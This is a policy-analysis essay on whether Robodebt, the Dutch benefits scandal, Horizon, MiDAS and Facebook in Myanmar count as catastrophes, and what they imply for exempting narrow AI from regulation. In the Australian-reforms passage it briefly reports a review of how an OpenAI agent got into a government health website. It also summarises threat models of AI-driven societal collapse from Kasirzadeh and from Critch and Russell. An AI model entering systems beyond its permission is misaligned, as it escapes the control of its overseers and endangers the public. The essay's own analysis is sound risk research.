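Scanlon's original theory did not allow people to object to a principle by citing how many of them it would burden. Parfit (2017) argues in *Responses* that this is a mistake. If a principle required doctors to give one person 20 more years of life rather than give a thousand others five more years each, the thousand could reasonably object, since they would lose 5,000 years between them. Zhang (2024) notes in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* that Scanlon later wrote that he had been "under no illusion that I had solved the problem of aggregation".

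Relevance also leads to circular choices. Kelleher discusses an example by Alastair Norcross in which saving 1,000 people from losing both arms outweighs saving one life, and saving a million people from a broken leg outweighs saving the 1,000. But a broken leg is not relevant to a death, so saving the life outweighs preventing the million broken legs. Norcross finds it strange that a permissible choice among the three can become wrong because another option disappears. Kelleher replies that this is not unusual. If each of three Scrabble players always beats one opponent and loses to the other, the best bet depends on who is still in the tournament. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* defends *Limited Aggregation* against another objection, by Joe Horton.

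These theories are less useful for defining a catastrophe, because they only cover whether one harm counts against another. Under them, a million broken legs count for a great deal against lost arms but for nothing against a death, so there is no fixed measure of how much the broken legs matter. Kelleher also distinguishes how bad an outcome is from what someone ought to do about it. Calling something a catastrophe is mainly a judgment about how bad it was. Someone could consistently save one life rather than cure a million headaches and still think the headaches were, in total, very bad.

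### Robodebt by its average and by its worst-off

The method of counting harms can determine whether it would be more important to prevent Robodebt or an accident that kills 50 people.

Someone who adds up all harms needs a way to compare money with deaths. Suppose a death counts as much as a loss of A$5 million, which is roughly the value Australian officials put on a life in cost-benefit analysis. The A$1.763 billion demanded would then be equivalent to about 353 deaths, and the A$751 million collected to about 150. Robodebt comes out much worse than the accident on either figure. (An economist might object that the government gained what the recipients lost, but the question here is how much the victims suffered.)

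Limited aggregation gives the opposite answer if every recipient lost only the average amount. An unlawful demand for about A$4,070 is serious, but it does not seem close enough to death in severity to count against it. Preventing the accident would therefore be more important even if the government had sent such demands to millions more people.

But the average represents hardly anyone's experience. A$4,070 might be an unpleasant surprise to a person with savings, but it was more than seven fortnights' income for a single adult living on an unemployment benefit of about A$550 a fortnight. Voorhoeve's principle accounts for this difference by giving more weight to people who are already badly off. The average also obscures the harm to people whom the debts pushed towards bankruptcy, severe illness or suicide.

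Counting the worst-off separately changes the result. The three known suicides count the same as deaths in the accident, which leaves a difference of 47 deaths. If bankruptcy and severe mental illness are serious enough to be weighed against death, and 50 such cases matter as much as one death, then Robodebt would match the accident with 2,350 cases (47 × 50), or about one in 184 recipients. At 20 cases per death, 940 would be enough, or one in 461. Nobody has counted these cases, so the comparison remains open.

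| View | If everyone lost the average | If the worst-off are counted separately |
|---|---|---|
| Add up all harms | Robodebt is worse | Robodebt is worse by a larger margin |
| Add up only comparable harms | The accident is worse, whatever the number of debts | Depends on how many people suffered severely |
| Taurek | Each accident victim lost more than any recipient | Some recipients lost as much as the accident victims |

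The average also makes it easy to overlook a small risk of death. There were at least three suicides among 433,000 people, or about one for every 144,000. An official approving a single letter could dismiss a risk that small, but an official approving the whole scheme could expect several deaths. Ignoring small chances is another mistake Parfit describes in *Reasons and Persons*.

### Slow violence and chronic disasters

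Other writers object mainly to how easily people miss slow harms, and less to how people count them. In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), the literary scholar Rob Nixon describes violence that happens gradually and out of sight, such as toxic pollution and the long aftermath of wars. News organisations and politicians respond to dramatic events, which slow violence rarely produces. Its victims are often poor, so they also have less power to draw attention to it.

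In *Everything in Its Path* (1976), the sociologist Kai Erikson also argued that a chronic disaster, which builds up slowly, can do the same kind of psychological damage as a sudden one. He had studied survivors of the 1972 flood at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, which killed 125 people after a coal company's dam collapsed. He found that they suffered from the loss of their close-knit communities as well as from the flood. In a chronic disaster, people may fail to defend themselves because they are misinformed about the danger or can't do anything about it.

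Robodebt fits that description well, since its unexplained notices left many recipients with little means of challenging a debt. But the recipients were strangers scattered across Australia, and the scheme did not destroy a community as the flood did. Nixon and Erikson give good reasons not to exclude a harm merely because it is slow. Nixon calls such harm violence, though, and neither writer establishes how large a slow harm must be to count as a catastrophe.

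### Kasirzadeh's accumulating disruptions

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that slow harms from AI could eventually cause a catastrophe even by a strict definition. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. Discussions of such risks usually involve a superintelligent system that causes sudden disaster. Kasirzadeh adds an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse.

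She borrows her method from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disruption begins in one part of society, such as a labour market or an election, and spreads to others that depend on it. Disruptions from different AI systems then make each other worse. As institutions weaken, they become less able to correct problems, so each new disruption does more damage. Beyond some threshold, a shock that a healthy society would survive is enough to cause collapse.

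Her illustration is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made it hard to trust any information, surveillance has spread to democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack on power grids across three continents then causes blackouts, market crashes and riots. Governments struggle to coordinate a response because each faces crises and failing infrastructure at home. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

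In this argument, the earlier disruptions matter because they help cause the collapse, and the collapse is the catastrophe. The argument does not depend on adding up harms to different people, so a defender of the single-event definition could accept all of it and still deny that Robodebt was a catastrophe.

Whether smaller harms add up to a catastrophe depends largely on whether institutions recover between disruptions. Suppose an institution starts with 100 units of public trust and loses 10 in each scandal. If it regains all 10 before the next one, it can continue indefinitely. If it regains only 7, it loses a net 3 each time and has 40 left after 20 scandals. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis requires something like this incomplete recovery, and institutions connected closely enough for one failure to spread.

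One objection to Kasirzadeh's argument is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. These connections make global disruption more likely, but the damage wouldn't necessarily be permanent, and the world economy recovered from the pandemic. She also answers the objection that her model is too complex to be useful, arguing that complexity is a reason to monitor how harms interact. She leaves locating the thresholds and testing models against historical data to future research.

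Her argument is therefore about what could happen. The 2040 scenario is a thought experiment rather than a forecast, and it provides no evidence that Robodebt, the Dutch scandal or any other past case brought a society closer to collapse. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025), she argues for dealing with present harms whether or not they accumulate. She and a colleague reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and found that only a very small fraction explicitly concerned extinction. She wants policy to address already observable failures, partly because this builds the ability to handle larger ones.

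### Institutional damage and public trust

Institutional damage is a lasting loss of an institution's ability to act lawfully, correct its errors or be trusted. The two welfare scandals are a partial test of whether institutions recover.

During Robodebt, Australia's welfare departments failed in all three respects. They acted unlawfully for years, ignored tribunal rulings that could have corrected them, and misled the Ombudsman. But the damage also has to last to count as a catastrophe. The court case, the royal commission and the anti-corruption investigation suggest that Australia's other institutions were strong enough to correct the departments, although they took too long.

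The Dutch damage may have lasted longer. If NRC's sources are right about the warning letters, the agency that had treated honest parents as fraudsters could no longer reject unfounded claims, because politicians and senior officials feared mistreating the same parents again. It also remained slow to compensate genuine victims, even when courts imposed penalties.

Surveys of public trust give less clear evidence. The OECD regularly asks people in its member countries to rate their trust in national government from 0 to 10, and counts scores of 6 or more as at least moderately high. In Australia, that share rose from about 38% in 2021 to about 46% in 2023, the year the royal commission reported. In the Netherlands, it fell from about 49% to about 44% over the same period.

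These figures can't show what either scandal did to trust. Australia elected a new government in 2022, and both countries went through the later stages of the pandemic and a sharp rise in prices. The first survey also came after both scandals were public, so it is not a baseline.

National surveys would probably miss even a large effect on the victims. The 433,000 people with unlawful debts are about 2% of Australian adults, so a random sample of 2,000 would include roughly 43 of them. If the scandal had reduced trust by 30 percentage points among these people and not at all among others, the national figure would have fallen by less than one point. The 43,000 recognised Dutch victims are about 0.3% of adults, or about six people in a sample of that size.

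A better study would follow benefit recipients over time and compare those who received a false debt with similar people who did not. It could also examine whether people stopped claiming benefits they were entitled to, because a survey may miss people who avoid the welfare agency out of fear.

### The case for keeping the word strict

The strongest reason to deny that the welfare scandals were catastrophes is that both countries could recover. A catastrophe overwhelms the people and institutions that would normally repair the damage. The scandals were serious injustices, but Australia and the Netherlands kept control of their futures. They kept their courts, parliaments and public finances. They investigated what had gone wrong, changed their practices and paid large sums to the victims. The Dutch cabinet resigned, and voters could choose another.

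Toby Ord, who studies existential risk, similarly describes a catastrophe as "a single decisive event", not a combination of events that is bad in total (quoted in Kasirzadeh). Ord is writing about threats to humanity's whole future, where it matters most whether anyone will be left to repair the damage.

Keeping the word "catastrophe" narrow is also useful in practice, because it marks the harms for which people are willing to take extraordinary precautions, such as banning a technology before it has hurt anyone. Such precautions are expensive, and governments cannot take them against every program that might treat people unjustly. If every grave injustice is called a catastrophe, officials will either regulate ordinary software as strictly as nuclear reactors or stop taking the word seriously. Slow harms also leave time for correction, whereas after a sudden disaster it may be too late.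 Refusing to call Robodebt a catastrophe does not excuse it, since "unlawful", "cruel" and "corrupt" are severe criticisms.

This argument is persuasive about the two states but less so about the victims. Time for correction helps only if someone with power uses it, and the Australian government continued Robodebt for almost three years after the first public warnings. The second settlement came more than six years after the practice ended, and most of the Dutch parents who applied for further damages were still waiting in 2026. Victims also had to fight the institutions that were supposed to protect them before recovery began.

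Delay and incomplete payment show that repair was poor, not that it was impossible. The irreversible losses are a stronger objection to the strict view. Refunds can't bring back Rhys Cauzzo or Jarrad Madgwick, and where a benefits debt was the deciding factor in placing a child in foster care, compensation can't return the years the child spent there. But a fatal road accident is also irreversible, so permanence alone does not make a catastrophe. The number of people who suffer such losses must matter too.

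A definition of catastrophe could include slow harms without becoming too broad if it counted only deaths and comparably serious permanent losses, and added them up only when they had a common cause. A slow harm would then need as many victims as a sudden one to qualify. Debts that the government refunded would not count, however many there were, so MiDAS would probably not qualify. Whether Robodebt did would depend mainly on how many recipients became severely ill and never recovered, which is unknown.

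## Whether the cases count against exempting narrow systems

A critic who cites these cases against an exemption for narrow systems has to show that the software caused a good part of the harm and that it resembles the systems the exemption would cover.

### What would have happened without the software

Attributing harm to a narrow system requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. In four of the cases, the natural comparison is the same institution pursuing the same policy with staff and paper files. For Facebook, it is a chronological feed.

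| Case | Would the harm have occurred? | Would it have reached as many people? | Would someone have stopped it sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Some of it | No | In many individual cases; doubtful for the whole scheme |
| Dutch benefits scandal | Most of it | Probably, though partly different families | Probably not |
| Facebook in Myanmar | The persecution would have; the effect on the killing is unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
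| Horizon | Not the shortfalls that its faults created | No | Probably |
| MiDAS | Some, if staff had followed the same rules | No | Probably |

Robodebt's calculation could be done by hand. According to BTW Media, staff had averaged incomes in limited circumstances for years, and the department ran a manual version of the scheme in 2015, before the online system began in 2016. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, also calls income averaging a "longstanding practice". He is defending his own evidence to the royal commission, but the department's earlier use of averaging partly supports him on this point.

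Some unlawful debts would have arisen without the software, but far fewer. At 20,000 reviews a year, officers would have finished about 90,000 in the scheme's four and a half years. Even if every review had produced an unlawful debt, that would have been only about a fifth of the 433,000 people who received one. To match the software's pace, the department would have needed about fifty times as many officers, and their wages would probably have used up the expected savings.

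Horizon is the only case in which much of the harm came from faults in the software rather than from the rules it was given. Paper accounts contain mistakes too, but a mistake in one branch's ledger affects only that branch, whereas the Dalmellington fault occurred in 88 branches. Postmasters could also have traced a mistake on paper. In Michigan, employees could have applied the same rules as MiDAS, but more slowly, and some would probably have noticed that they were accusing innocent people. The agency's later review overturned a much smaller share of the findings that an investigator had handled than of the fully automated ones.

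The Dutch model made much less difference to the total. Only about one in six of the victims recognised by January 2024 had been through a check that the model triggered. Without the model, officials would probably have applied the same harsh rules to other families.

It is harder to judge whether people would have stopped the harm sooner. Officers who contacted employers would have prevented many false Robodebts. But the scheme survived because officials ignored legal advice and misled the Ombudsman, and they could have done both to protect a manual scheme. A manual scheme might even have lasted longer, because it would have produced fewer complaints for newspapers to report. Norway's wrongful fraud convictions came about without software.

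None of these questions has a firm answer for Myanmar, because nobody has separated the feed's effect from everything else that fuelled the violence.

### Bad policy and the software that applied it

Some experts on Robodebt think the technology was incidental. Anton van den Hengel, who directs an AI research centre in Adelaide, wrote that the problem was the policy and that the technology "was asked to do something daft" (University of Adelaide, *A failure of artificial intelligence*, 2021). After the royal commission reported, he said the scheme involved no AI, only "ordinary human decision-making applied at scale" (Bushell-Embling, *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures*, 2023). On this view, governments should prevent another Robodebt by improving their legal advice, public service and ministers. The Dutch case supports him, since parliament and the courts had accepted the harsh rules.

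However, to say "at scale" is to concede that the software mattered a good deal, because the scale came from it. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the royal commission's conclusion that removing the human element "was a key factor in the harm it did". Speed also mattered, because the department sent huge numbers of notices before most recipients had any chance to show that the method was wrong.

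Automation can also help officials avoid blame. Nobody at the Michigan agency had to decide that a particular claimant had lied, and Dutch reviewers could not tell a parent why they were reviewing her file. British courts presumed that Horizon worked, so the Post Office did not have to prove it in each case. There is less evidence for this argument than for the one about scale, because officials also avoid blame in organisations without much software, and the Post Office's lawyers and managers made their own choices about what to disclose.

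Dividing the blame into percentages is a mistake when policy and software multiply each other's effects. Suppose officers review 20,000 files a year and wrongly raise a debt in 5% of them, which makes 1,000 false debts. The government then adopts a method that is wrong 40% of the time and software that reviews a million files a year, which together produce 400,000 false debts. The new method alone would have produced 8,000, an increase of 7,000, and the software alone would have produced 50,000, an increase of 49,000. Those increases account for only 56,000 of the 399,000 additional false debts. The other 343,000 occurred only because the government made both changes.

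In this example, either a lawful method or a slow process alone would prevent most of the harm. Blaming the policy therefore doesn't justify leaving the software unregulated, and blaming the software doesn't excuse the policy.

### Critch and Russell on diffuse responsibility

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify large-scale harms from algorithms by asking who created the technology and what they expected. Both are computer scientists at Berkeley. They count harm to individuals as "societal-scale" when it is widespread enough, so Robodebt can qualify without a single large event. Their classification works through a series of questions:

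1. If no unified group, such as a company or a government, is primarily accountable for creating the technology, the harm comes from diffusion of responsibility.
2. If there is such a group but it expected no major effect on society, the impact was bigger than expected.
3. If it expected a major effect but no substantial risk, the impact was worse than expected.
4. If it anticipated harm but did not intend any, it showed willful indifference.
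5. If it intended harm, it used the technology as a weapon, either as a criminal or as a state.

Their real example of diffuse responsibility is the 2010 "flash crash", when many companies' trading algorithms interacted and wiped more than US$1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. Narrow systems caused this loss in a single event, and it was a thousand times California's financial threshold. But the loss was a fall in share prices, which California does not count, and people were able to reverse it afterwards.

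None of the five cases counts as diffuse responsibility in this strict sense, because one organisation owned each system or answered for its use. Responsibility later spread among the ministers, lawyers, courts, auditors and suppliers who could each have done something to stop the harm. Critch and Russell's question about who built a system can therefore have a clear answer even when it is unclear who should have switched it off.

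The right category also changes as people learn more. Robodebt fits "worse than expected" for any official who honestly thought averaging was lawful, but "willful indifference" for one who had read the legal advice and carried on. Facebook's history has a similar turning point, because by 2019 its employees had raised a concern like one in a story by Critch and Russell. In the story, a company's automated testing attracts users by causing problems among them. Employees object, but the company keeps putting off changes to a profitable strategy, and an outside audit fails because nobody can interpret the system. The army's part in Myanmar is harder to place, because the classification questions concern what a system's creators intended, and the army was exploiting somebody else's product.

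Critch and Russell also explain how copying can make a harmless rule dangerous. A bot that persuades one person to have lunch in Central Park gives that person a pleasant walk, but a million copies persuading a million people would make the park unbearable. They conclude that developers should make a system behave more cautiously as the number of copies grows. Averaging, which was tolerable when an officer used it in a few files with the recipient's agreement, became disastrous as the default for hundreds of thousands.

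They want governments to eventually regulate algorithms like food and drugs, with an institution that monitors interactions among many systems. Most of their examples are invented, so they show how such harms could happen but not how often. Still, none of their categories depends on whether a system is general, so a narrow system could cause harm in any of them.

### The five systems on autonomy, generality and intelligence

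The cases bear on Aguirre's proposal only if the systems have the properties he wants to regulate. His further examples help in rating the systems. He counts financial trading bots as strongly autonomous but not image classifiers, and AlphaFold as strongly intelligent but not Apple's voice assistant Siri.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Strong: it went from a mismatch to a debt with little or no human review | Weak: it compared incomes | Weak: an officer could judge overpayments far better |
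| Dutch risk-classification model | Weak: it scored applications and officials decided | Weak: it estimated the chance of errors | Probably weak: nobody has shown that it matched expert reviewers |
| Facebook's feed | Arguable: it chose posts without review but did no many-step tasks | Weak: it ranked posts, though on any subject | Arguably strong: no editor could predict so many users' reactions |
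| Horizon | Weak: staff entered transactions and people decided to prosecute | Weak: it kept accounts | Weak: it made errors that a careful bookkeeper would not |
| MiDAS | Strong: it accused people and had their tax refunds seized | Weak: it looked for benefit fraud | Weak: the agency reversed most of its findings |

The intelligence ratings depend on how one describes the task. If Robodebt's task was to divide a number by 26, it was better than any human expert, as a pocket calculator would be. But the department used it to establish whether people owed money, and it did that very poorly. The royal commission described a set of business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

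Robodebt and MiDAS acted with very little oversight but had almost no capability, so each had only one strong property. They would be outside Aguirre's tiers anyway because they did not learn. They provide no evidence about what happens when a narrow system is both autonomous and highly capable, the combination that a rule for systems strong in two properties would cover.

The Dutch model is a harder case for Aguirre's scheme. It counts as AI under his definition and was probably weak in all three properties. That would put it in the lowest tier, with no requirements before training or deployment, even though it used nationality unlawfully. Data protection law would still have applied, but the tiers would not have addressed the problem.

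Of these cases, Facebook's feed comes closest to testing the exemption. If it is strong in autonomy and intelligence, it belongs in the tier that requires a safety case and independent audits before deployment. Yet its narrowness would still give it a safe harbor from strict liability. Once the safe harbors turn into lighter regulation, Aguirre would need to say which of the two rules applies to a feed. But the evidence that the software caused the harm is also weakest in this case.

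Critics of an exemption should therefore use Robodebt to support the point that low capability does not make a system safe, not to predict what highly capable narrow AI will do. Robodebt, Horizon and MiDAS did damage partly because they were worse at the job than the people they replaced. A test that grows stricter only as systems become more capable is badly suited to the danger from systems that perform poorly.

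Defenders of the exemption must be consistent as well. If they exclude Robodebt because it was not AI, they must also exclude the thousands of payroll and banking programs that have run for decades without a disaster. The record then covers mainly systems that learn. To support a rule for narrow systems that are also autonomous and capable, it includes only a few kinds, such as trading bots, self-driving cars and perhaps feeds, which have existed for a much shorter time. They also cannot treat the missing proof about Myanmar as proof that the feed was harmless, because the company held most of the data that could settle the matter.

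The cases are famous because they went wrong, so neither side can use them to estimate how often narrow systems in general cause disasters.

### A separate remedy for unjust automation

A defender of the exemption can accept every criticism of Robodebt and reply that it calls for a different law. A prohibition on dangerous AI is meant to prevent irreparable harm, whereas a benefits claimant needs a lawful calculation, an explanation and an appeal. Laws on explosives don't cover unfair parking fines, and nobody considers that a defect. Aguirre takes this view of inappropriate automation.

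Australia is already developing its rules for advanced AI models separately from its rules for automated decisions by government agencies. On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Albanese and three other ministers announced that they would legislate safety and security duties for companies with the most advanced models, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Companies would have to allow independent evaluations and report incidents quickly, and a new regulator would enforce the duties. The government has not yet published a draft law or said which models it would cover. On the same day it released a review of how an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website. The Attorney-General leads the work on automated decisions.

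The reply is sound in principle, and it would be odd to judge a law on frontier models by whether it stops false welfare debts. But it justifies leniency only if the other law exists and works. Politicians have limited time, and a government that has passed a prominent AI law may feel less pressure to deal with the software in its own offices. Anyone relying on the reply therefore has to check, country by country, whether the other law exists.

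### What European law covers

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The developer must manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. A public authority must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the system, and people can ask for an explanation of certain decisions. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

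The Dutch model would probably fall under these rules, because it learned from data and scored individuals. The authority might argue that the model only chose files for checking and did not assess eligibility. The Act also has its own exemption for narrow systems, which takes some out of the high-risk category if they perform only a "narrow procedural task". The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, as the Dutch model did, and profiling is one of the ways in which narrow systems do most damage.

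Robodebt, Horizon and MiDAS would probably fall outside the Act. Its definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, and the introductory text excludes programs that only execute rules written by people. The Act would therefore cover only one of the four systems that led to false debts or accusations, the one that contributed least to the total harm.

Data protection law partly fills this gap. Hogan Lovells notes that Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits, by default, solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The prohibition applies whether or not the software learns. MiDAS's fraud findings would have been an obvious candidate for it in Europe, although a national law can authorise automated decisions if it includes safeguards. The prohibition is harder to apply to the Dutch model, because an official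 who did not know the model's score made the final decision.

A February 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice strengthened the right to an explanation. According to Hogan Lovells, an authority or company cannot satisfy this right just by handing over a complicated description of its algorithm. The Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on the right in April 2026. The stronger right would have helped parents who could not find out what was wrong with their paperwork. Paying Dutch childcare providers directly, as has been proposed, would do more because it would protect parents from mistakes by officials as well as by software. Since this is a reform of the policy, it would not require a definition of AI.

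For feeds, the EU relies mainly on the Digital Services Act. Every online platform except the smallest must explain the main factors in its recommendations. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties:

- They must assess each year whether their services, including their recommender systems, create systemic risks, for example to fundamental rights, public security or elections.
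- They must reduce the risks they find, if necessary by changing the algorithm.
- They must offer at least one feed that does not use profiling.
- They must pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

The fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. The threshold is based on how many people a platform reaches, which Aguirre's conditions for safe harbors don't consider. Giving researchers access could also produce the kind of records that nobody outside Facebook had for Myanmar.

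But the Act concerns risks within the EU, so it would not have obliged Facebook to assess the danger to the Rohingya. The optional feed is also a weak safeguard, because most users may never select it and the 2020 American experiment suggests that a chronological feed has its own drawbacks. A platform could therefore follow all the rules and still contribute to violence in a country where it has many users but few obligations.

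### Australia's unfinished reforms after Robodebt

UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* reports that the Australian government accepted the royal commission's recommendations for a legal framework on automation and a body to monitor it. Three years after the commission reported, neither was complete. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, the Attorney-General still has to develop the framework.

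The government repeated one of Robodebt's mistakes. In November 2025 it made an automated tool mandatory for deciding how much support older people receive. Human assessors collected the information but could not override the result, and many people who asked for a reassessment because their health had declined got a lower level of support. The department received 834 requests for internal review, and the Ombudsman began an investigation. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, objects in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), a statement about her own bill, that the eventual correction applies only to "clearly incorrect" cases in aged care.

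The disability insurance scheme may go further. A 2026 bill allows computers to make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, warned that automated decisions would become harder to review. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reported that the bill passed a vote in August.

Chaney's bill is closer to what the commission wanted. It would require human override for high-risk decisions, a public register of systems and audits by the Ombudsman. It would also generally forbid agencies to automate discretionary judgments, according to the machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). OPAX, a site that tracks the Australian parliament, records no progress since Chaney introduced the bill on 7 September. Private members' bills like this one seldom become law without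 the government's support.

From 10 December 2026, Australian government agencies and larger companies must disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions computer programs make or help to make. Carroll & O'Dea's *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026) explains that the duty covers rule-based software and decisions about benefits. Even a spreadsheet with formulas can count, and breaches may lead to civil penalties, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026). So the duty would cover Robodebt, which the EU's AI Act would probably miss.

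More disclosure is badly needed. iTnews reports that Australia's information commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so. But a general statement in a privacy policy would not have told a Robodebt recipient how the department had calculated her debt, and it would not have stopped the department from collecting it.

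Australia is also preparing rules for feeds. The government's Digital Duty of Care Bill would let people over 16 choose whether to see recommended posts in their main feed, according to TRT Haber's *Avustralya'da kullanıcıların sosyal medya platformlarına doğrudan dava açabilmesi gündemde*. Planned amendments would let users sue platforms directly and set the maximum penalty at 5% of a platform's revenue. The government expected the Senate to pass the bill with support from the Greens.

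Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, assesses the reforms made or planned since the scandal. He thinks they protect individual rights better and may help with systemic harm, but do little about the more powerful structural causes. If he is right, a claimant has a better chance of getting a wrong debt corrected, but a government under pressure to save money still has largely the same reasons to try a similar scheme.

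### Exempt from a ban, from strict liability or from oversight

"Exempting narrow systems" can mean three very different things, and the cases do not count equally against them.

The cases give almost no reason to oppose exempting narrow systems from a general prohibition. The Australian department had matched income records for years without mass injustice, because officers checked the results. A ban on all such software would have stopped this useful practice along with the harmful one. A prohibition can target a particular use instead. The EU's AI Act, for example, already bans some forms of social scoring, even by narrow systems, and a legislature could similarly forbid debts based only on averaged income.

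An exemption from strict liability is harder to defend. Aguirre argues that fault-based lawsuits are inadequate for advanced AI because fault is hard to trace and cases take years. The same was true of these much simpler systems. Robodebt's victims waited years for an inquiry to find out what officials knew, and postmasters needed Fujitsu's records to show that Horizon was at fault. If an agency were strictly liable for false debts, claimants would not have to prove what anyone knew or intended.

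Strict liability would not have solved every problem, because claimants who no longer had to prove fault would still have to prove causation. Even without the immunity that defeated their lawsuit, the Rohingya refugees would have to show that the feed contributed to the attacks. Aguirre's version applies to those who develop and operate advanced AI. Extending it to every narrow program would expose many small software firms to claims over systems that rarely hurt anyone. The cases support a more limited rule for public bodies and others with the power to take people's money or prosecute them. Such an organisation should have to prove a debt with evidence other than its own software's output, and pay for the loss if the debt is false.

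The cases count most strongly against exempting narrow systems from all oversight. Aguirre does not propose this for narrow systems in general, since ordinary law continues to apply and most safe harbors require an approved safety case. But a safety case for narrowness would have to show only that a program had a fixed, limited scope of tasks. Robodebt's designers could easily have shown that, and doing so would not have established whether averaging was lawful.

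Useful oversight would depend on what the software is allowed to do to people and how many people it can affect. Before an agency used a program to cut benefits or accuse people of fraud, an independent reviewer would check its legal basis and test it on past cases with known answers. Staff would need the power to override it, and the agency would have to watch for sudden increases in debts, complaints and successful appeals. Robodebt would have failed the legal check in 2014, when the government's own lawyers raised the problem, if the officials who wanted the scheme could not choose which advice the reviewer saw.
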